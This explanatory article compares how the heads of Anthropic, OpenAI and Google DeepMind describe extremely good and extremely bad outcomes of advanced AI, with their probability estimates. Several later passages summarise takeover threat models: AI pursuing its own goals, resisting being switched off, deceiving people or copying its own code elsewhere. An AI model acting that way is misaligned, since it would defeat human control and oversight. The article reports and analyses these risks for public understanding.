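# How AI lab leaders describe extremely good and extremely bad outcomes of advanced AI

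## Who the three leaders are and how they came to name two extremes

Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. These companies build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. All three men say AI could make human life enormously better, and all three have signed a statement that treats it as a possible cause of human extinction. Readers of their essays and interviews can easily mistake a remark about how good or bad things could get for one about how likely that is, and journalists have made this mistake more than once.

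### The three people

Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He came to AI from the life sciences. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on what AI could do if everything goes right, he mentions professional experience in biology and neuroscience, including work on measuring proteins. He later worked at Google and then at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research, before leaving with several colleagues to start Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 companion essay on risks, he says that he and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks.

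Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to a biographical introduction from Stanford eCorner (2024), he dropped out of Stanford, spent seven years on an app company called Loopt, and was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab. He still ran it on 1 December 2026, when Moore (2026) reported in *The rate of change has really been astonishing* on his appearance at an Amazon Web Services conference.

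Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it four years later, as Gizmodo recounts. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he gave up the title of chief executive on 5 August 2026. According to the messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis now chairs Google DeepMind, serves as chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, and still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab day to day and oversees its Gemini models. In October, The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) correctly called Hassabis cofounder and chair. He was in charge of the lab when he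 made his statements before August, and has since advised the people who run it.

### The terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. The three leaders define it slightly differently, and Altman has said he expects people to disagree widely about when anyone has achieved it.

Superintelligence, a more distant prospect, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word standard with a 2014 book. The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* quotes his definition of it as an intelligence that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

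Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. His definition is the most detailed of the three. A powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number and speed matter because a few million experts working many times faster than people could change the balance of power between states.

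Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. It is separate from capability, since a system can be very good at reaching goals nobody wanted it to have.

The last term, p(doom), began partly as a joke and is now common in interviews. It means a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe, but speakers differ on what counts as catastrophe. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% next to Amodei's 25%. Hinton's figure is for human extinction within three decades, while Amodei's is for a future that goes "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

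### From 2015 to "lights out"

Altman publicly described a good and a bad outcome of AI together in 2015, some months before OpenAI existed. He was running Y Combinator at the time, and an Airbnb executive was interviewing him on stage at an Airbnb conference. Altman said AI would "probably most likely" bring about the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime. Weinberger (2015) published highlights from the interview the same day in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*.

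Altman's remark was half a joke. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* complains that people now repeat the line without its second half, and argues that Altman was acknowledging a tension, not making a forecast. That defense only partly works, because the second half, about great companies, doesn't make the end of the world any less likely. The informal setting and a "sort of" in the fuller wording do weaken the remark as evidence.

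Altman also made the point seriously. In the same interview he said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. In a blog post that year, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine indifferent to people could wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals can make use of resources that humans are using. He compared this to people washing their hands, which they do because they don't want bacteria there, not because they bear them ill will.

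Later pairings present the good and bad outcomes as alternatives, but in the 2015 joke the great companies come first and the end of the world follows. Great companies are also a fairly modest good. A more balanced pair appeared on 11 December 2015 in the post announcing OpenAI, with Altman and Elon Musk as its co-chairs (OpenAI, 2015). Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the post that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine" how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". These two outcomes are alternatives of similar size, and which one happens depends on what people do.

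The best-known pairing came seven years later, on 12 January 2023, when Altman spoke with the journalist Connie Loizos at an event held by her venture capital newsletter, StrictlyVC. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six weeks earlier. There are two transcripts, the lightly edited *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* and StrictlyVC's machine-made *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), and they agree on everything relevant here.

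An audience member asked Altman for his best-case and worst-case scenarios for AI, then rephrased the question as what he would and would not like to see.

Altman described the good case first. He called it "so unbelievably good" that he found it hard to imagine, though he could roughly picture parts of it, and he said that anyone who starts talking about it sounds like "a really crazy person". He said AI systems might help people discover more in a single year than humanity has in seventy thousand. People might launch probes across the universe and find out what is going on there. He also said there might be unbelievable abundance, and systems that help people resolve deadlocks and live their best lives.

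The bad case got one sentence. He thought it important to say, and it was "lights out for all of us".

He then said he was more worried in the short term about "an accidental misuse case", in which someone gets hold of something super powerful, though he broke off before saying what. He was not imagining an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He thought traditional AI safety thinkers reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what AGI will be like, but he said he could see the misuse case clearly. Nobody could overstate the importance of safety and alignment work, he said, and he wanted much more of it. But he rejected the idea that alignment researchers are the good people and capabilities researchers the bad ones, because progress on either had so far helped the other.

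In 2023 Altman did not say how AI would cause the catastrophe, though his 2015 post had described an indifferent machine that would use our resources for other purposes. His dismissal of the evil AI also overlooks that earlier argument, which did not require the AI to be evil. One reader made a similar objection in a comment under the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. The reader agreed that misuse would do more of the harm in the short term, but thought the short term might be quite short and doubted that misuse and misalignment could be separated so neatly. If someone steals a model and runs it recklessly, the theft is misuse, but the model's own misalignment may turn it into a catastrophe for humanity.

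### The extinction statement

Four months later, all three leaders put their names to a statement about the bad extreme. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that lowering the risk of AI driving humanity extinct should be "a global priority", like work against nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to whole societies. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei together as the chief executives of top AI labs. More than 350 people signed, according to IT Brew (2023), including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's leaders.

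Signing the statement commits a person to rather little. A signatory accepts that extinction from AI is possible, that people can do something to lower the risk, and that governments and others should give this work the same priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't describe how it would happen. It also doesn't call for a pause in development or mention AI's benefits. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that it was kept short to open up discussion and to let experts who worry about severe risks see how many others do too. The press release had a stronger headline, which put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", but the signatories signed only the sentence.

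People could sign the sentence with very different views of how likely extinction is. Lila Ibrahim signed it as chief operating officer of Google DeepMind. Asked about the likelihood, Ibrahim said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess, Royle reported in August 2026. Someone who put the risk at 40% could also have signed. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and a small chance of extinction can be a priority for the same reason.

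### Three claims that people run together

When a lab leader says that AI could be wonderful or catastrophic, listeners may take this to mean any of three things. The first is that a very good outcome and a very bad one are both likely enough to take seriously. The second is that the extremes are more likely than a mixed outcome. The third is that one extreme is more likely than the other.

These come apart. Suppose a person divides all the possible outcomes into very bad, in between and very good, and assigns them probabilities *B*, *M* and *G*, which add up to 1. The range is wide if *B* and *G* are both too large to ignore. The extremes beat the middle if *B* + *G* is greater than *M*. One extreme beats the other if *B* and *G* differ. Four invented forecasters show how the claims combine:

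| Very bad / in between / very good | Wide range? | Extremes likelier than the middle? | One extreme likelier than the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 90% / 5% | Yes | No | No |
| 45% / 10% / 45% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2% / 90% / 8% | Yes | No | Yes, the good one |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes, the bad one |

All four of these people could have given Altman's January 2023 answer word for word. The questioner asked only for the best and worst cases, and Altman described those without bringing up anything in between. His answer is decent evidence that he thought the range of outcomes was very wide and that he took the bad end seriously enough to raise it in front of an audience of investors, but it doesn't support either of the other two claims.

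Some of the coverage went further than Altman had. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, told readers of Fortune that even OpenAI's chief executive considered the technology's future a "toss-up". A toss-up matches, or nearly matches, the second row of the table, where two outcomes are about equally likely and hardly anything lies between them. Altman had given no odds. There is a different mistake in the headline of Jimenez, *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'*, which joins the worst case to the worry about accidental misuse. Altman may well have thought that misuse could end that way, but he raised it as a separate and nearer concern, and the worst he said of it was "super bad".

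He came closest to a forecast that evening when answering a later question about how far off AGI was. He said he thought we were heading for the safest world, in which AGI comes soon but its abilities then grow slowly. That is optimistic about the pace of change, but it leaves open how much danger would remain even in that world.

Other statements do bear on which extreme is likelier. Taken literally, the 2015 joke implies that the bad one is. Amodei is more optimistic in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He does not say there how much of the remaining probability he assigns to outcomes between the two extremes.

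## What they say an extremely good outcome would be

In January 2023, Altman called the good case "so unbelievably good" but gave few details. All three leaders have since described it more fully. Amodei's account is the most detailed and the easiest to check, because he gives rates, percentages and dates.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, after years of talking mostly about risks. He had focused on risks partly because he thought he could do more good that way, since market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks. He also thought that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology, and that science-fiction themes such as uploaded minds put most people off. He dislikes leaders who talk like prophets bringing salvation. He wrote the essay because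 he thinks fear isn't enough to motivate people and they need hope as well.

In "Machines of Loving Grace," Dario Amodei describes what powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," could do in the five to ten years after it arrives if everything goes right. He doesn't say how likely that is.

To judge how fast things would move, he borrows an approach from economics and asks, for each task, how much extra intelligence would help and what else would run short. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He rejects the view that superior intelligence would solve every problem within seconds or days. He also rejects the view that data and social constraints limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. He credits Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias with raising this second view as a serious concern, though he doubts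 they fully hold it.

Amodei names five things that could limit how much AI achieves and how quickly. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vast increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly. Human laws and habits slow progress, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. He expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with work on cells in a dish.

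His case for rapid progress is strongest in biology. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or way of measuring, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He argues that the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters, and that many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

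This leads him to the "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine advance 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10, a tenfold rate. He is also open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very skeptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though both scenarios require at least a hundredfold rate, because he assumes a constant delay that no amount of intelligence can remove. Suppose the total time is *T* = *L* + *W*/*s*, where *L* is the fixed delay, *W* is the number of years the work would take humans, and *s* is the speed-up on everything else. If, for illustration, *L* is 4 years and *s* is 500, a century of progress takes 4.2 years and a millennium takes 6.

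His forecasts for the period include:

- prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease
- a fall of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases
- prevention of Alzheimer's, and cures for most genetic disease and most mental illness
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years

The 95% cut in cancer deaths goes beyond the trend he cites for it. He says death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in another 50 years and 87% in another 100, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. Compressing a century of that progress into less time would therefore not be enough. He gives reasons to think AI might beat the trend, such as drugs that stop cancers very early and treatments fitted to each tumor's genome.

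The lifespan forecast has weaker support. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and a similar rise now would require slowing aging. He acknowledges the difference and replies that smooth long-term trends are always made up of very different parts. He also points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, which is some evidence that aging can be slowed but weak evidence that people will manage it within a decade. He accepts that even if they did, they might not know it by then.

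Amodei accounts for the physical and institutional delays that critics say such timelines ignore, but he may underestimate them. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He allows about a year for a drug that works really well, which is plausible if its effects are large and quick. Testing a drug against aging would take much longer, unless scientists find biological markers that reveal its effect early, as he hopes they will.

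He is less confident about AI's effects on societies than about its effects in laboratories. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, twice the rate the fastest East Asian economies sustained. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where GDP is about $2,000 per person, to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take roughly the whole decade, and longer after accounting for population growth.

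On peace and governance, he sees no strong reason to think AI naturally favors democracy. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that join them. On work, he expects people to keep finding meaning in relationships and difficult projects, even if an AI could do the projects better.

In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which would put these gains between 2031 and 2036. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it might be one to two years away, as Fortune (2026) reported. That would move the gains to roughly 2032 to 2038.

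### Altman's gentle path to an enormous change

Altman posted his own vision, *The Intelligence Age*, a few weeks before Amodei's. He expected that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. He wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 to 5,000 days is about five and a half to just under 14 years, so the phrase covers 2030 to 2038.

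Altman acknowledged that AI would disrupt the labor market, but he thought most jobs would change more slowly than people expect, and he remarked that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. According to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), he also warned that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that "wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. Axios pointed out that he didn't address the fear of a superintelligence turning against its creators. It also noted that OpenAI was reportedly raising about $6 billion at the time, which gave him a reason to describe a valuable future. He offered few specifics that readers could check.

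Altman went further in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. A "singularity" is a period in which AI improves itself and the world so quickly that nobody can see far beyond it, and he wrote that the takeoff had already started. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Ideas and the ability to carry them out have long been the main limits on progress, he argued, so with abundant intelligence and energy and good governance, people could "theoretically have anything else". AI would speed up AI research, robots would build more robots and data centers, and the cost of intelligence would fall to near the cost of electricity.

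Altman uses "gentle" to describe the path of a change that he still expects to be large. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, and people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next. He thought living through this would probably feel "impressive but manageable", because exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is true as long as the growth rate stays constant, since each year of doubling feels much like the last. But he also said that a decade's research might be done in a year, or even a month. Research would then move 10 or 120 times faster, and people who had adapted to the old rate might not manage the new one.

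Altman proposed two steps to reach this future. The first is to solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any one person, company or country control too much of it.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman's "best path forward" skips the hard part, because it tells people to solve alignment without telling them how. Zvi also thought its two steps conflict, because if AI systems act on what everyone collectively wants, it isn't clear how much freedom individual users have to direct them. And he doubted that people would adapt as they did to earlier machines. In chess, a human working with a computer could for a while beat the computer alone, but eventually the human added nothing. Zvi also accused Amodei's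 *Machines of Loving Grace* of skipping the hard part. Amodei has a better defense, since he says openly that he is setting the risks aside, and he later wrote a long essay about them. Altman was proposing a plan, so it is fair to ask how anyone would carry out its first step.

Altman partly answered this in two posts from 2026, though he didn't present them as a reply. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) wrote that widespread flourishing is "not guaranteed", and that a few companies could end up holding the power that superintelligence brings. He also wrote that "the future won't be all bad or all good". This is one of his clearest statements about outcomes between the extremes, and it suggests that his best and worst cases aren't the only two he expects. The remark is imprecise, though, because even a future that is wonderful for nearly everyone would not be all good.

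In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that they did not want a future of "entirely automating everything", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They want people to keep deciding what is worth doing. Yet the first of OpenAI's three goals is to build an automated AI researcher, and they expect that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The two aims are compatible if people keep setting the direction, but the post does not explain how they would do so as AI systems do more of the work.

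Altman and Pachocki also called alignment a hard research problem and said they would need AI's help to make enough progress on it. The first step therefore now has a method, although it depends on AI systems to help establish whether AI systems can be trusted. They also supported an international body that could help slow frontier development when necessary.

### Hassabis's radical abundance

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an April 2025 interview with Perrigo (2025), Hassabis described a best case ten or more years away in which AI has helped to cure perhaps all diseases and people are "traveling the stars". He calls the economic side of this radical abundance, and he thinks it follows from solving a few "root-node problems", whose solutions open up many others.

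Hassabis's main example is energy. If AI helps scientists develop fusion, better batteries or superconductors, clean energy would cost almost nothing. That would make it affordable to turn seawater into drinking water, ending water shortages, and to split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Cheap rocket fuel would make it easier to reach space and mine asteroids. Hassabis argues that one person's gain in resources would then no longer have to be another's loss.

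Hassabis has already solved one root-node problem, protein folding. In an interview at Stanford in June 2026, he recalled that decades of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 protein structures (McDowell, 2026). AlphaFold predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, and DeepMind released them for free. He said about three million researchers now use them. This is evidence that AI can open up a whole field at once. But protein folding suited AI unusually well because there was a database to learn from and a clear measure of success. Even if energy were free, people would still have to pay for many new power plants, desalination plants and pipes. Hassabis himself says the infrastructure for mining asteroids would take decades.

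Hassabis compares AI's impact to that of the Industrial Revolution. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he told The Guardian in 2025 it would be "10 times bigger" and "maybe 10 times faster". He has since dropped the "maybe", and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as saying the change would unfold "over a decade instead of a century". Ten times the impact in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year, but impact has no unit, so the number mainly shows that he expects something huge. The comparison also doesn't specify whether the change would be good. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Hassabis expects a turbulent transition before any "new golden era of discovery".

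He told Perrigo that AI is "almost like the cavalry", because he doesn't expect countries to act together fast enough on climate change. But his good outcome seems to need the same kind of collective action on AI, and he said in the same interview that whether countries and companies would cooperate on it kept him up at night.

### How the three compare

| | What the good outcome includes | When | Main conditions |
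|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Most diseases cured, lifespans doubled, rapid growth in poor countries, stronger democracies | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | The risks don't derail it, democracies lead, and people work to spread the gains |
| Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy, rapid discovery, a personal AGI for everyone | The 2030s | Alignment first, then wide access and good governance |
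| Hassabis | Perhaps all diseases cured, almost free clean energy, resources from space | Ten or more years from 2025, with decades for space infrastructure | Responsible development, international standards and a new political philosophy |

The lab leaders agree most closely on medicine and on science as what drives progress. They differ over what else would make the outcome good. Amodei cares a great deal about which governments lead, Altman puts more weight on everyone having AI tools, and Hassabis cares most about ending resource scarcity.

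All three visions depend on people meeting certain conditions, so they are limited evidence of how likely such an outcome is. Its probability is the chance that people meet the conditions, multiplied by the chance that the benefits follow if they do. In these essays and interviews, the leaders mostly argue that the benefits are likely to follow. A reader could accept everything they say and still think people are unlikely to meet the conditions.

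### Who would get the benefits

Greater total wealth wouldn't necessarily make everyone richer. If the economy's output rises tenfold, anyone whose share of it falls by more than 90% ends up poorer. Fast Company Middle East's *The problem with Sam Altman’s vision for a ‘shared prosperity’ from AI* raised the issue of uneven benefits in response to *The Intelligence Age*. Perrigo pressed Hassabis harder on it. Some people would own the asteroid mines and others wouldn't, and land would still be finite. Workers also helped win democracy by threatening to withhold their labor, a threat that means little if AI can do the work.

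Hassabis accepted much of this. He argued abundance would remove a major source of inequality and conflict, but not people's desire for power, which politics would have to deal with. On democracy, he said perhaps society would have to evolve into "something else that's better". He told Perrigo that he hadn't spent much time on the question and probably should.

Amodei is fairly optimistic about access to new technologies within rich countries, because markets tend to make valuable technologies cheaper, as they did with cell phones, and because voters will demand treatments that transform their lives. He worries more about wealth. He thinks people will keep their economic value for a while, since they can specialize in whatever AI does less well or less cheaply. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the current economic system stops making sense. He suspects that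 a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution, and that nobody has worked out the rest yet.

Altman's usual answer is to increase the supply. In a September 2025 post on data centers, Altman (2025) imagined that a given amount of computing power might either cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and argued for building enough to do both. More computing power could well make AI cheap to use, but it wouldn't give people an income if their work had lost its value. Altman acknowledged this problem in March 2026, observing that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes if people can't "outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. The next month OpenAI published a 13-page paper that proposed rethinking everything from taxes to the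 length of the workday, and Fortune (2026) found that many readers doubted the company's motives.

More recently, Altman has predicted a lot of churn within industries but no collapse in total employment. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* notes that, through March 2026, the Yale Budget Lab had found no meaningful change in the mix of US occupations or in how long workers in the most exposed jobs stayed unemployed. If that continued, most people would keep their wages and bargaining power, and distribution would be much easier. But those figures describe an economy without superintelligence, which the abundance Altman promises would require.

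## What they say an extremely bad outcome would be, and how likely they think it is

Each leader's good future depends on people meeting certain conditions, and his bad future is mostly what he expects if they fail. Altman is the clearest example. In 2025 he wanted people to solve alignment and then give everyone access to superintelligence. In September 2026 he warned of two disasters, one in which nobody controls AI and one in which a few people use it to control everyone else. Of the three leaders, only Amodei seems to have put a percentage on a bad outcome, and journalists often misreport which outcome he meant.

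### Amodei's 10% to 25%

In July 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported Amodei's warning that people might lose control of AI. *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (Newcomer, 2023), a podcast episode from 17 October, repeated his then-recent estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

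Human extinction would certainly count as such an event. So might an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, or a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Amodei's range therefore sets an upper limit on how likely he thinks extinction is, but no lower limit. Someone who gives the whole group of catastrophes a 25% chance could put extinction at 20% or at 1%.

In mid-2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity and gave Amodei's figure as 10% to 25%. It then said that AI's makers see perhaps a one in five chance that the technology "wipes away our species".

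On 17 September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom) on stage in Washington. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly", which is broader than extinction, and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* says the question was specifically about AI destroying humanity, but it may have been looser, since an Axios post reproduced in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* describes it as how likely AI is to end "in disaster".

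Amodei's 25% can't refer to job losses alone, because he thinks serious labor market disruption is much more likely than that. He had already warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Windows Central's headline connects the 25% to job losses and security risks. The two men did discuss lost jobs, and job losses and security risks could both be part of a future that goes really badly.

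His two percentages also add up to 100, so taken literally they exclude anything in between, such as a future in which AI cures many diseases while millions of people lose their livelihoods. His later writing takes that sort of future seriously, so he was probably simplifying for a live audience.

In June 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei about a 10% to 25% chance of "civilizational collapse". In the extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he stood by the figure and argued that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it. When Chang said nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing, he agreed and said 25% was too high. He also said he was "increasingly optimistic".

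By then his range had stayed the same for almost three years, even though AI had changed enormously and interviewers had described the bad event in at least three different ways. Good and bad news may have canceled out. More likely, the range is his rough way of saying that catastrophe is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

### Five groups of risks

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine that his "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world around 2027, with a population of 50 million. He sorts the dangers it would pose into five groups. Zvi quotes and discusses these at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

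Amodei calls the first group "autonomy risks". The new country might have goals of its own and be strong enough to impose them on everyone else. Models already do things their makers never intended, and he expects some of this behavior to become more focused and persistent as models take on longer tasks. Some of it could be destructive, though he doesn't think AI will inevitably seek power. He also doubts that well-behaved AI systems would always keep the others in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and many could fail together.

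Amodei warns that even perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous if terrorists could use it. He worries most about biological weapons, which until now have required rare skills. He thinks the best counterargument is that the disturbed people who might want to kill at random are too erratic to make good use of AI's help. Zvi replies that the damage from such attacks varies enormously, so the first successful one could cause a pandemic.

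Amodei also fears that a dictator or a company could use advanced AI to seize power. Autocrats today depend on police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI could remove this limit. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democratic governments and AI companies.

The last two groups are economic disruption and indirect effects. AI could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in a few hands without harming anyone physically. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as Amodei hopes, people might struggle to cope with rapid changes to human biology or to find a purpose in life.

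These outcomes are not equally bad, since a society could recover from mass unemployment but not from extinction. The essay does not divide the 25% among them, and Amodei writes that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which previewed the essay, presented it as a warning of imminent danger to civilization unless people act quickly. The essay is urgent, but Amodei also says that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that some or all of the risks may never materialize.

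He wants people to discuss these risks without what he calls "doomerism". He uses the word for both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He considers the belief false and self-fulfilling, presumably because people who hold it stop trying to prevent doom. In his view, some of the least sensible people dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and provoked a backlash. He still thinks the danger was much closer in 2026 than in 2023.

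Zvi objects that Amodei misrepresents people who are more worried than he is. Amodei writes that pessimists assume an AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", and that real models are psychologically more complicated. Zvi quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, who says the number of goals makes no difference. Yudkowsky says people in his field talk about a machine that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, but a machine that wanted a hundred things would still benefit from having more resources and from stopping people from switching it off.

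Yudkowsky is right that having many goals doesn't make a machine safe. But Amodei also questions whether AI will pursue its goals so single-mindedly. Today's models often don't. Zvi expects more capable ones to, but that is a prediction. Amodei's essay partly answers the criticism by accepting what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimists' view. He writes that an AI that is intelligent, acts on its own and is hard to control could be an existential danger, even if nobody can say exactly how the disaster would happen. He and Zvi therefore agree that AI could take over. They disagree about how likely this is if people don't do much more to prevent it, and Amodei's essay gives no estimate of that.

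### Altman's two failures

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), an unsigned company post from 6 November, calls the potential benefits of AI enormous but adds that "we treat the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic". It says nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", which will take more technical work. Treating the risks as potentially catastrophic is a policy that OpenAI could hold even if it thought a catastrophe unlikely.

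Altman was more specific in a September 2026 post, where he named two ways AI progress "could go very badly" (as reported in Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). In one, humans lose control of AI, which Altman called unacceptable. He wanted safety and alignment techniques to stay ahead of what models can do. In the other, one person, company or country uses an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, with results that could be "extremely dystopian". He said people would have to follow a "narrow middle path" between the two.

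Avoiding both dangers is difficult because precautions against one can worsen the other. The most powerful systems are easier to guard and monitor if only a few organizations have them, but those organizations gain enormous power. Giving everyone access spreads power more widely but makes a dangerous system much harder to withdraw.

Altman's "middle" path runs between two disasters and leads to the abundant future he has described elsewhere, not to a moderate outcome. He calls the path "narrow", but a narrow path can still be safe, so the word doesn't indicate how likely disaster is. His two categories also leave out a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to start a pandemic, although accidental misuse was his main short-term worry when he gave his "lights out" answer in 2023.

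Altman seems never to have given a p(doom), unless his 2015 joke about the end of the world counts. People who compile such figures list his only as above zero. More recently he told Axios, for *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that AI companies are "sailing in unknown waters". That would be a reasonable reason not to give a number, though he didn't offer it as one.

### Hassabis's "non-zero"

Hassabis refuses on principle to give a probability. When the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked for his p(doom) in early 2024, he said the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun about the danger was a sign that nobody knows. He thought it was nonsense to put a probability on the effects of such a transformative technology. But he said the risk was non-zero, which was reason enough to debate and research it well before AGI arrives. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

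He worries about two kinds of risk. One is that people will misuse AI. In a February 2025 interview with Axios, he asked how anyone could stop "bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends", a problem he thinks open-source AI makes worse. The other is that AI systems will act more and more on their own. In another 2024 interview, he told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that developers needed better tests of whether a system can deceive people or copy its own code elsewhere. He said that if a system lied about disobeying instructions, that might be a reason to pause its training.

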